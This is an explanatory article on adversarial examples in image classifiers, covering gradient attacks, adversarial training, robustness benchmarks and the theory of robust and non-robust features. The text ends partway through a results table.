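# Robust and Non-Robust Features in Image Classifiers, and the Geometry of Their Representations

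## What are adversarial examples and robust training?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In the best-known cases, a neural network that labels a photograph correctly can give a confident wrong answer after changes to the pixels that a person would not notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and nobody has eliminated it since. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples instead of clean images. It helps a good deal, but it leaves many images open to attack and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary ones.

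Researchers disagree about why such small changes fool classifiers. One explanation is that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Related work studies the geometry of a network's representations, meaning how the network arranges images internally, and whether adversarial training changes that arrangement.

### From an image to a label

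To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs that are 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is 3,072 numbers. Every image belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or truck. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

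A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The results are the layer's activations. The vector of all the activations an image produces at a layer is the image's **representation** at that layer. We can describe representations geometrically by treating each one as a point in a space with one dimension per activation.

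The final step is linear. The **penultimate layer** is the last layer before the linear classifier, which takes the representation there and computes one weighted sum per class. (In ResNet-18, a common small network, that representation has 512 numbers.) These sums are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, and the network's label is the class with the largest one. Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

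$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on the training images.

### How small is a small change?

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. If a network labels an image $x$ correctly, another image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when the network gives $z$ a different label, $z$ lies within a distance ε of $x$, and $z$ is a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1. The number ε is the **perturbation budget**, and the set of images the attacker may choose from is the **threat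 model**.

The choice of distance determines which perturbations are allowed. The perturbation is $\delta = z - x$. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and its ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The most common setting on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

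The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it on one colour value, moving that value by half its range, or spread it evenly, moving each value by only about 2.3 steps. A perturbation that changes every value by the full ℓ∞ allowance of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The two budgets describe differently shaped regions around the image, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

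Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls perceptibility subjective and treats the norm as a proxy for it. Neither norm measures what people see, but both are easy to compute and enforce.

### Two ways to find an adversarial example

Random noise of this size rarely fools a network. Successful attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient, as it does the gradients used in training.

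The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one such gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed moving every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The size of each gradient entry doesn't matter, because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each input value separately, and the attack can use the full limit for every value. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, this attack would be the best possible one.

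Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. For CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, that is roughly $96m$. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and (for weights of equal size) the sum typically moves by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or $1.7m$. The first perturbation is no larger than the second in either norm, but it has more effect because it lines up with the weights.

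In practice the method did a lot of damage. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues drove the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. (That budget is far larger than 8/255, but the digits stay readable.)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one, so it can follow a loss that curves. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

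1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or that has left the valid range.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection in step 4:

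$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single problem:

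$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, PGD produces perturbed versions, and the training algorithm updates the weights on those versions with their original labels. For the next batch, PGD attacks the updated network.

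Training on perturbed images works only if the perturbations are close to the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, the error stayed between 86% and 91%.

PGD may not find the true maximum of the loss, which has many local peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. They also found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

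Adversarial training also takes more computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack increases the computation for each training iteration about ninefold. Many current recipes, including theirs, use a variant called TRADES, whose loss balances performance on clean images against performance on attacked ones.

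### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a network labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Nobody can check every allowed perturbation of a 3,072-number image, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this count can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it, because a stronger attack might succeed where the first one failed.

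PGD can greatly overstate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein traced part of this overstatement to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss. When a network's logits are very large, the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. They demonstrated this on one published defence by dividing all its logits by a constant. This changed none of the network's decisions but restored the gradients, and the measured robustness fell.

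Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 networks. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not a definitive one. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) later presented an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 54 of 60 CIFAR-10 networks.

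RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence, and they rank networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. For example, a network with an add-on called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but it ranks second because an adaptive attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

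A few methods avoid the problem by proving that no allowed perturbation can change the label, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One such network on the leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### How robust are the best networks?

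Robust accuracy has improved slowly since 2017. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The leaderboard lists their method at 44.04%, so their figure has held up well against later attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues' network holds first place with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it there in June 2026. It is very large and was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's own.

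The highest published figure as of late 2026 appears to be slightly above that, at 74.97%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports it for a vision transformer. The leaderboard does not list this network, and the figure comes from AutoAttack alone, so the MeanSparse case is a reason not to rely on the difference.

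Most robust networks score well below these. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the average of the leaderboard's 98 robust entries for this setting with standard networks, the best of which reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Part of the gap between robust and standard networks comes from differences in architecture, but among the 41 entries whose exact architecture has a published standard score, clean accuracy was still 7.92 points lower on average.

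| Network (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Source of the figures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, WideResNet-34-10 | RobustBench | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Mean of 98 robust networks | Bunzel | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer ViT-L/2 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

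Small networks trained with little compute score near the middle of this range. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Even the best network in the table loses about 21 points of accuracy under attack, and the standard network's accuracy falls to zero.

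The right target may not be 100%, though. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their network and showed them to three people and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or made it look like another class. If people got every remaining test image right, they would average about 90%, and the team's extrapolation from many training runs also levels off near 90%. All three people were members of the research team, so the exact number is uncertain. Still, the examples show that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a person sees, at least when the attack targets a robust network. The network also remains about 15 points below human performance, and the team estimated that closing this gap by scaling up current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

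### Earlier explanations

In 2013 and 2014, researchers first guessed that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps together with overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are instead too linear, so many tiny changes add up, as in the weighted sum above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported evidence against this linearity assumption, finding that networks were more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues proposed an explanation based on high-dimensional geometry. The LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes their test case, in which a network had to tell apart two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet the shape of its decision boundary implied that misclassified points existed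 on the spheres. These explanations concern the network's function or the space it works in, whereas the 2019 feature account starts from patterns in the data.

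## What makes a feature robust or non-robust?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature broadly, as any function that takes an image and returns a number. One feature might measure how furry the animal in a photograph looks. Another might be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. The paper classifies features by how well they predict the label and whether they still do so when someone attacks the image.

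### The definitions

The definitions are simplest with two classes, whose labels $y$ are +1 and −1. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature $f$ so that its mean over the data is 0 and its mean square is 1. Without the scaling, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

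When the two classes are equally common, the left-hand side is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label. If the correlation is negative, $-f$ is useful instead.

A feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to $x$, such as all those with ℓ2 norm at most ε. The infimum, the lowest value the attacker can reach, is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image.

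A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It predicts the label on unchanged images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still uses these definitions, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives a multi-class version, in which the perturbation leaves a non-robust feature correlated with some other class.

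The definitions use averages, so they can miss differences in the shape of a distribution. Two classes might have the same mean on an input coordinate but such different spreads that no small shift makes their distributions look alike. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) therefore discusses an alternative definition, under which a coordinate is non-robust if a perturbation can bring its distributions for the two classes close together.

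### A worked example

Suppose each input is two numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2)$. Given the label $y$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed, with means $y$ and $0.2y$ and variances 1 and 0.01. The attacker can change $x$ by at most 0.3 in ℓ2 norm.

To get the usefulness of each coordinate, divide its mean by its root mean square:

- For $x_1$, this is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1} = 0.71$.
- For $x_2$, it is $0.2/\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01} = 0.89$.

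The second coordinate is more useful even though its class means are closer together, because its values vary less. Its class means are two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for $x_1$.

The worst perturbation moves a coordinate by 0.3 towards the wrong class. The correlation for $x_1$ falls to $0.7/1.41 = 0.49$, so it is a robust feature. The correlation for $x_2$ becomes $-0.1/0.224 = -0.45$, so it is non-robust. With a budget of 0.1, both would be robust.

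### Why ordinary training does not distinguish them

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, whose sign gives the label. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f\, \mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$$

The standard loss depends on a feature's usefulness but not on how the feature behaves under attack, so training does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one. The adversarial loss is computed on the worst perturbation of each input and then averaged, so relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises this loss.

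The worked example shows how much this matters. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, give exact formulas for a linear classifier with weights $w$ on two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For an ℓ2 attack,

$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right), \qquad \text{attacked} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \mu - \varepsilon \|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right)$$

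where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu = (1, 20)$. Then $w^\top\mu = 1 + 4 = 5$, the denominator is $\sqrt{5} = 2.24$, and the length of $w$ is 20.02. Clean accuracy is $\Phi(2.24)$, or 98.7%. The attack subtracts $0.3 \times 20.02 = 6.01$ from the numerator, which leaves $\Phi(-0.45)$, or 33%.

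| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 33% |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 97.7% | 16% |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 84% | 76% |
| Most robust | (0.77, 0.65) | 88% | 78% |

The last row uses a theorem that the best robust classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - z)$, where $z$ is the allowed shift that minimizes the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) restates this theorem from earlier work.

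This classifier still gives the non-robust coordinate a fair amount of weight. The attacker has one ℓ2 budget for both coordinates. If we start from weights (1, 0) and add a small weight $t$ on $x_2$, the numerator rises by $0.2t$, while the attack's effect grows by only about $0.15t^2$. So a feature that is non-robust on its own can still help a robust classifier when combined with others.

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 removes this advantage because the attacker can move each coordinate by the full 0.3. The same small weight gains $0.2t$ but loses $0.3t$, so the best weight is zero. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) derives the same result for a larger example with two groups of coordinates of equal variance, where the best robust classifier ignores every coordinate whose mean is below ε.

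### The same feature can be robust to one attack and not another

No feature is robust in itself, only relative to a perturbation set. An earlier toy distribution shows this well. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, consider inputs with one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

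With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the strong feature $x_1$ alone gives 95% accuracy. Each weak feature alone gives about 51%, but their average gives 99.9% because the noise cancels out. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which reduces the accuracy of the average to about 0.1%. The same attack barely changes $x_1$, because its values are ±1.

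The comparison changes with the norm. The table gives the size of the perturbation needed to bring each signal to zero, using the mean values of the weak features.

| Norm | Strong feature $x_1$ | Average of the 10,000 weak features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest change) | 1 | 0.03 |
| ℓ2 (straight-line length) | 1 | 3 |
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes) | 1 | 300 |

The strong feature is far harder to remove than the weak features under ℓ∞, but far easier under ℓ1. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, on the toy distribution, if the ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the weak features and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong one, any classifier's error averaged over the two attacks is at least one half.

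Dan and colleagues give an even simpler case. Two problems have identity covariance and a mean vector of length 6, so they are equally easy without an attacker. The mean is spread evenly over all $d$ coordinates in the first problem and lies along a single coordinate in the second. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $6/\sqrt{d}$ can reduce accuracy on the first problem to chance but, when $d$ is large, can hardly affect the second.

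The choice of perturbation set therefore needs a justification from outside the data. Tsipras and colleagues say the right set depends on the domain. For images, researchers choose perturbations that people don't notice, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a fundamentally human phenomenon.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

On the toy distribution it must. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most $\delta$, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ budget of at least $2\eta$ is at most

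$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy can have up to 95% robust accuracy, which it achieves by using $x_1$ alone.

Suppose the label and $x_1$ are both +1, but the attacker has shifted the weak features to look like class −1. This input looks exactly like a clean input from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that answers +1 is right about the attacked input but wrong about the clean one. Within each class, the strong feature is right with probability 0.95 and wrong with probability 0.05, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

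The training loss determines whether a classifier favours clean or robust accuracy. For a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) with $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of $p$ on both. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to separate the handwritten digits 5 and 7. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

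Real images may not require this trade-off. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images of different classes are usually much further apart than typical perturbation budgets, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Learning such a classifier from data may still be impossible. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs, for any dataset size, a family of distributions that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm learns to classify clean inputs perfectly, but every learning algorithm given a dataset of that size averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family.

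Non-robust features can exist without a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a two-dimensional dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but training with standard losses produces a non-robust one. For Gaussian data and ℓ∞ attacks, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the exact condition under which the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. The coordinates that the classifier uses must all have means of the same size, at least ε, and no unused coordinate may have a larger mean. Real data would rarely satisfy this condition.

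### Two Gaussians and two ways to measure distance

The worked example is a small case of a theory that Ilyas and colleagues develop for two Gaussian classes, $x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_*, \Sigma_*)$. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the values under which the data are most probable, and labels an input by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. With unlimited clean data it recovers the true values. In the robust version, it picks the values that work best when an attacker moves every point to where the model fits worst, within an ℓ2 budget. (The covariance here describes the inputs, not a network's representations.)

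The covariance $\Sigma$ defines the Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$, which measures a step $\delta$ in standard deviations. In the worked example, a step of 0.3 along $x_1$ has a Mahalanobis length of 0.3, and the same step along $x_2$ has a length of 3. Both steps are the same size under the attacker's constraint. A direction is a non-robust feature if a step that is small under that constraint covers many standard deviations.

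**Vulnerability as mismatch.** The first theorem measures this mismatch. It replaces the fixed budget with a price: the attacker may use any perturbation but pays $C$ times its squared length. (The printed theorem omits the square, but the proof relies on it.) If $C$ is large enough for the attacker's best perturbation to be finite, the attack raises the loss of the standard classifier, up to a constant factor, by

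$$\operatorname{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

where $d$ is now the number of input dimensions. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when every direction has the same variance, so that the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With the worked example's variances of 1 and 0.01 and $C = 200$, the increase is 3.01, nearly all of it from the second coordinate. If both variances were 0.505, it would be 0.04. The formula does not contain the class means, because it measures how badly the fitted distribution describes attacked points and not how many of them the classifier gets wrong.

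**The robust covariance.** According to the second theorem, robust training still learns the true mean, but for small enough budgets it learns a different covariance:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

As the budget grows, $\lambda$ falls. With no attacker, $\lambda$ is infinite and $\Sigma_r = \Sigma_*$. As $\lambda$ falls, the identity matrix $I$ makes up more of $\Sigma_r$, which matters most in directions that had little variance. In the worked example, $\lambda = 10$ corresponds to perturbations with a root-mean-square length of about 0.29. The variances change from 1 and 0.01 to 1.19 and 0.137, and the weight on $x_2$ falls from 20 times the weight on $x_1$ to 1.7 times. This classifier has 91% accuracy on clean inputs and 77% under the attack with budget 0.3, close to the best possible robust accuracy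 of 78%.

**Gradient alignment.** The third theorem concerns the classifier's input gradient, which points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In the worked example, the angle between this gradient and the line joining the class means is 76° for the standard classifier and 49° for the robust one. The theorem proves such an improvement for the worst case over all possible means, so it doesn't guarantee one for every pair of classes. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks follow edges and other visible parts of an image, while those of standard networks look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation for this difference.

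These results depend on strong assumptions. The classes have opposite means and share one covariance matrix, and the learner knows the basis in which that matrix is diagonal. The learner fits a distribution instead of minimising classification errors. In the second theorem, the attacker applies one linear rule to all points and keeps to the budget only on average. This version of the problem matches the original exactly only as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

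A linear Gaussian model also explains little about how a neural network comes to rely on non-robust features during training. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, note that in some such models, standard and adversarial training converge to the same classifier. They instead study a two-layer convolutional network on inputs made of patches, where a few patches carry a strong robust feature and many carry a weak non-robust one.

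In Li and Li's model, the weight on a feature grows early in training at a rate that depends on the sum of the feature's cubed strengths over all patches. In their simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2 and fifteen have a non-robust feature of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The network therefore learns the non-robust feature first, and once the loss is near zero, it learns little of the robust one. Adversarial training starts the same way, but once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the attack cancels it and the network learns the robust feature, which happened at about epoch 150 in the simulation. Li and Li prove both outcomes for their model, with a one-step attack. The proof assumes that the data contain both kinds of feature, so it explains which kind a network learns but doesn't show that real images contain non-robust features.

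### Goh's objection

The formal definition may also count too much as a non-robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among linear functions of the image, $f(x) = a^\top x / \|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the root mean square of $a^\top x$. For these, the correlation under attack splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon \frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

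The first term is the feature's usefulness. The fraction in the second term measures its non-robustness, where $\|a\|_*$ is the dual of the attacker's norm (for ℓ2, the length of $a$). Goh plotted both quantities for trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10. The features were the singular vectors of the data, which are the directions along which the images vary, ordered by the amount of variation. Fine-grained, high-frequency patterns were both less useful and less robust, and useful but non-robust features were "conspicuously absent".

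Goh could, however, construct useful, non-robust features in two ways. The first adds up many weak, non-robust features, as in the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, and is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The second mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, non-robust one. For example, if we add a third coordinate $x_3$ to the worked example, consisting of pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the feature $x_1 + 10x_3$ has a correlation of 0.71 with the label, almost the same as $x_1$ alone. But an attacker can change this feature substantially with a small change to $x_3$, and its correlation term under attack is −1.42. The definition therefore classes it as a useful, non-robust feature, although all its predictive power comes from the robust $x_1$. Goh described finding a definition that separates the two constructions as an open problem.

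In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that their framework allows such mixtures and that a better definition is needed. They argued that their experiments nevertheless rule out mixtures as the explanation for their results. In one experiment, they perturbed each training image towards a wrong class and labelled it as that class. If the network's non-robust features were only mixtures, the perturbation would change the useless part and leave the predictive part pointing to the original class. A new classifier trained on these images would then learn to connect the predictive part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary test images. But the classifiers they trained this way did much better than chance.

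## Do classifiers rely on non-robust features?

The experiment in that reply comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who tested their account by changing the training data but not the training method. They first tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10, to see whether ordinary training would produce a robust network. They also built training sets in which mainly non-robust features indicated the correct class, to see whether networks trained on them could still classify normal photographs.

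### Filtering the training images through a robust network

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter. They treated its penultimate activations as the full set of features it uses. They built the "robustified" training set as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Call its penultimate representation of an image $g(x)$.
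2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image $x_0$ at random, whatever its class.
3. Starting from $x_0$, adjust the pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to make $\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$ as small as possible, where $x_r$ is the adjusted image.
4. Add $x_r$ to the new training set with the label $y$.

The new image $x_r$ has nearly the same robust-network representation as $x$, so the features that network uses predict the label $y$ about as well as before. The rest of $x_r$ should come from $x_0$, whose class is unrelated to $y$. This assumes that gradient descent leaves all other features unchanged, which Ilyas and colleagues had no way to enforce.

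As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1. They also made versions of both sets that started from random noise instead of a training image. The table shows how networks trained on each set performed on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with ℓ2 attacks.

| Training set | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
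| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, from images | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified, from noise | Standard | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Control, from images | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Control, from noise | Standard | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images gave about 48% robust accuracy at the smaller budget, compared with 4% for training on the original images. Training on the control set gave slightly higher clean accuracy but almost no robustness, so the matching procedure alone doesn't make a network robust. The control images tended to look like $x_0$ rather than $x$, so most of their labels would seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them still labelled 87.68% of normal test images correctly.

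Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network and the filter network had different architectures, so the images probably do not just encode the filter network's weights. They also attacked the robustified network with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with a second loss function, and its accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so these tests were weaker than current ones.

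The filter recovered only part of the robust network's robustness. At the larger budget, the robustified networks kept 22% to 29% accuracy, against 71% for adversarial training. To explain the shortfall at ε = 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues measured robust accuracy on three sets of images. It was 77% on the robustified training images, 62% on new images robustified the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images. So some of the loss comes from overfitting and some from the difference between robustified and ordinary photographs.

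Engstrom and colleagues see the robustified set as a counterexample to any claim that a standard part of training, such as batch normalisation or stochastic gradient descent, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. They don't claim that the data are the only cause. A network's architecture, for instance, might determine which of the available features it can learn.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

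The second experiment starts from a standard network. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class $t$ and ran 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation that made the network classify the image as $t$. They added the perturbed image, labeled $t$, to a new training set. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, so the images looked almost unchanged.

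They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, $t$ is equally likely to be any of the ten classes. In the permuted set, $t$ is always the next class in a fixed order, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified images with the correct labels. They did the same for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

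| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
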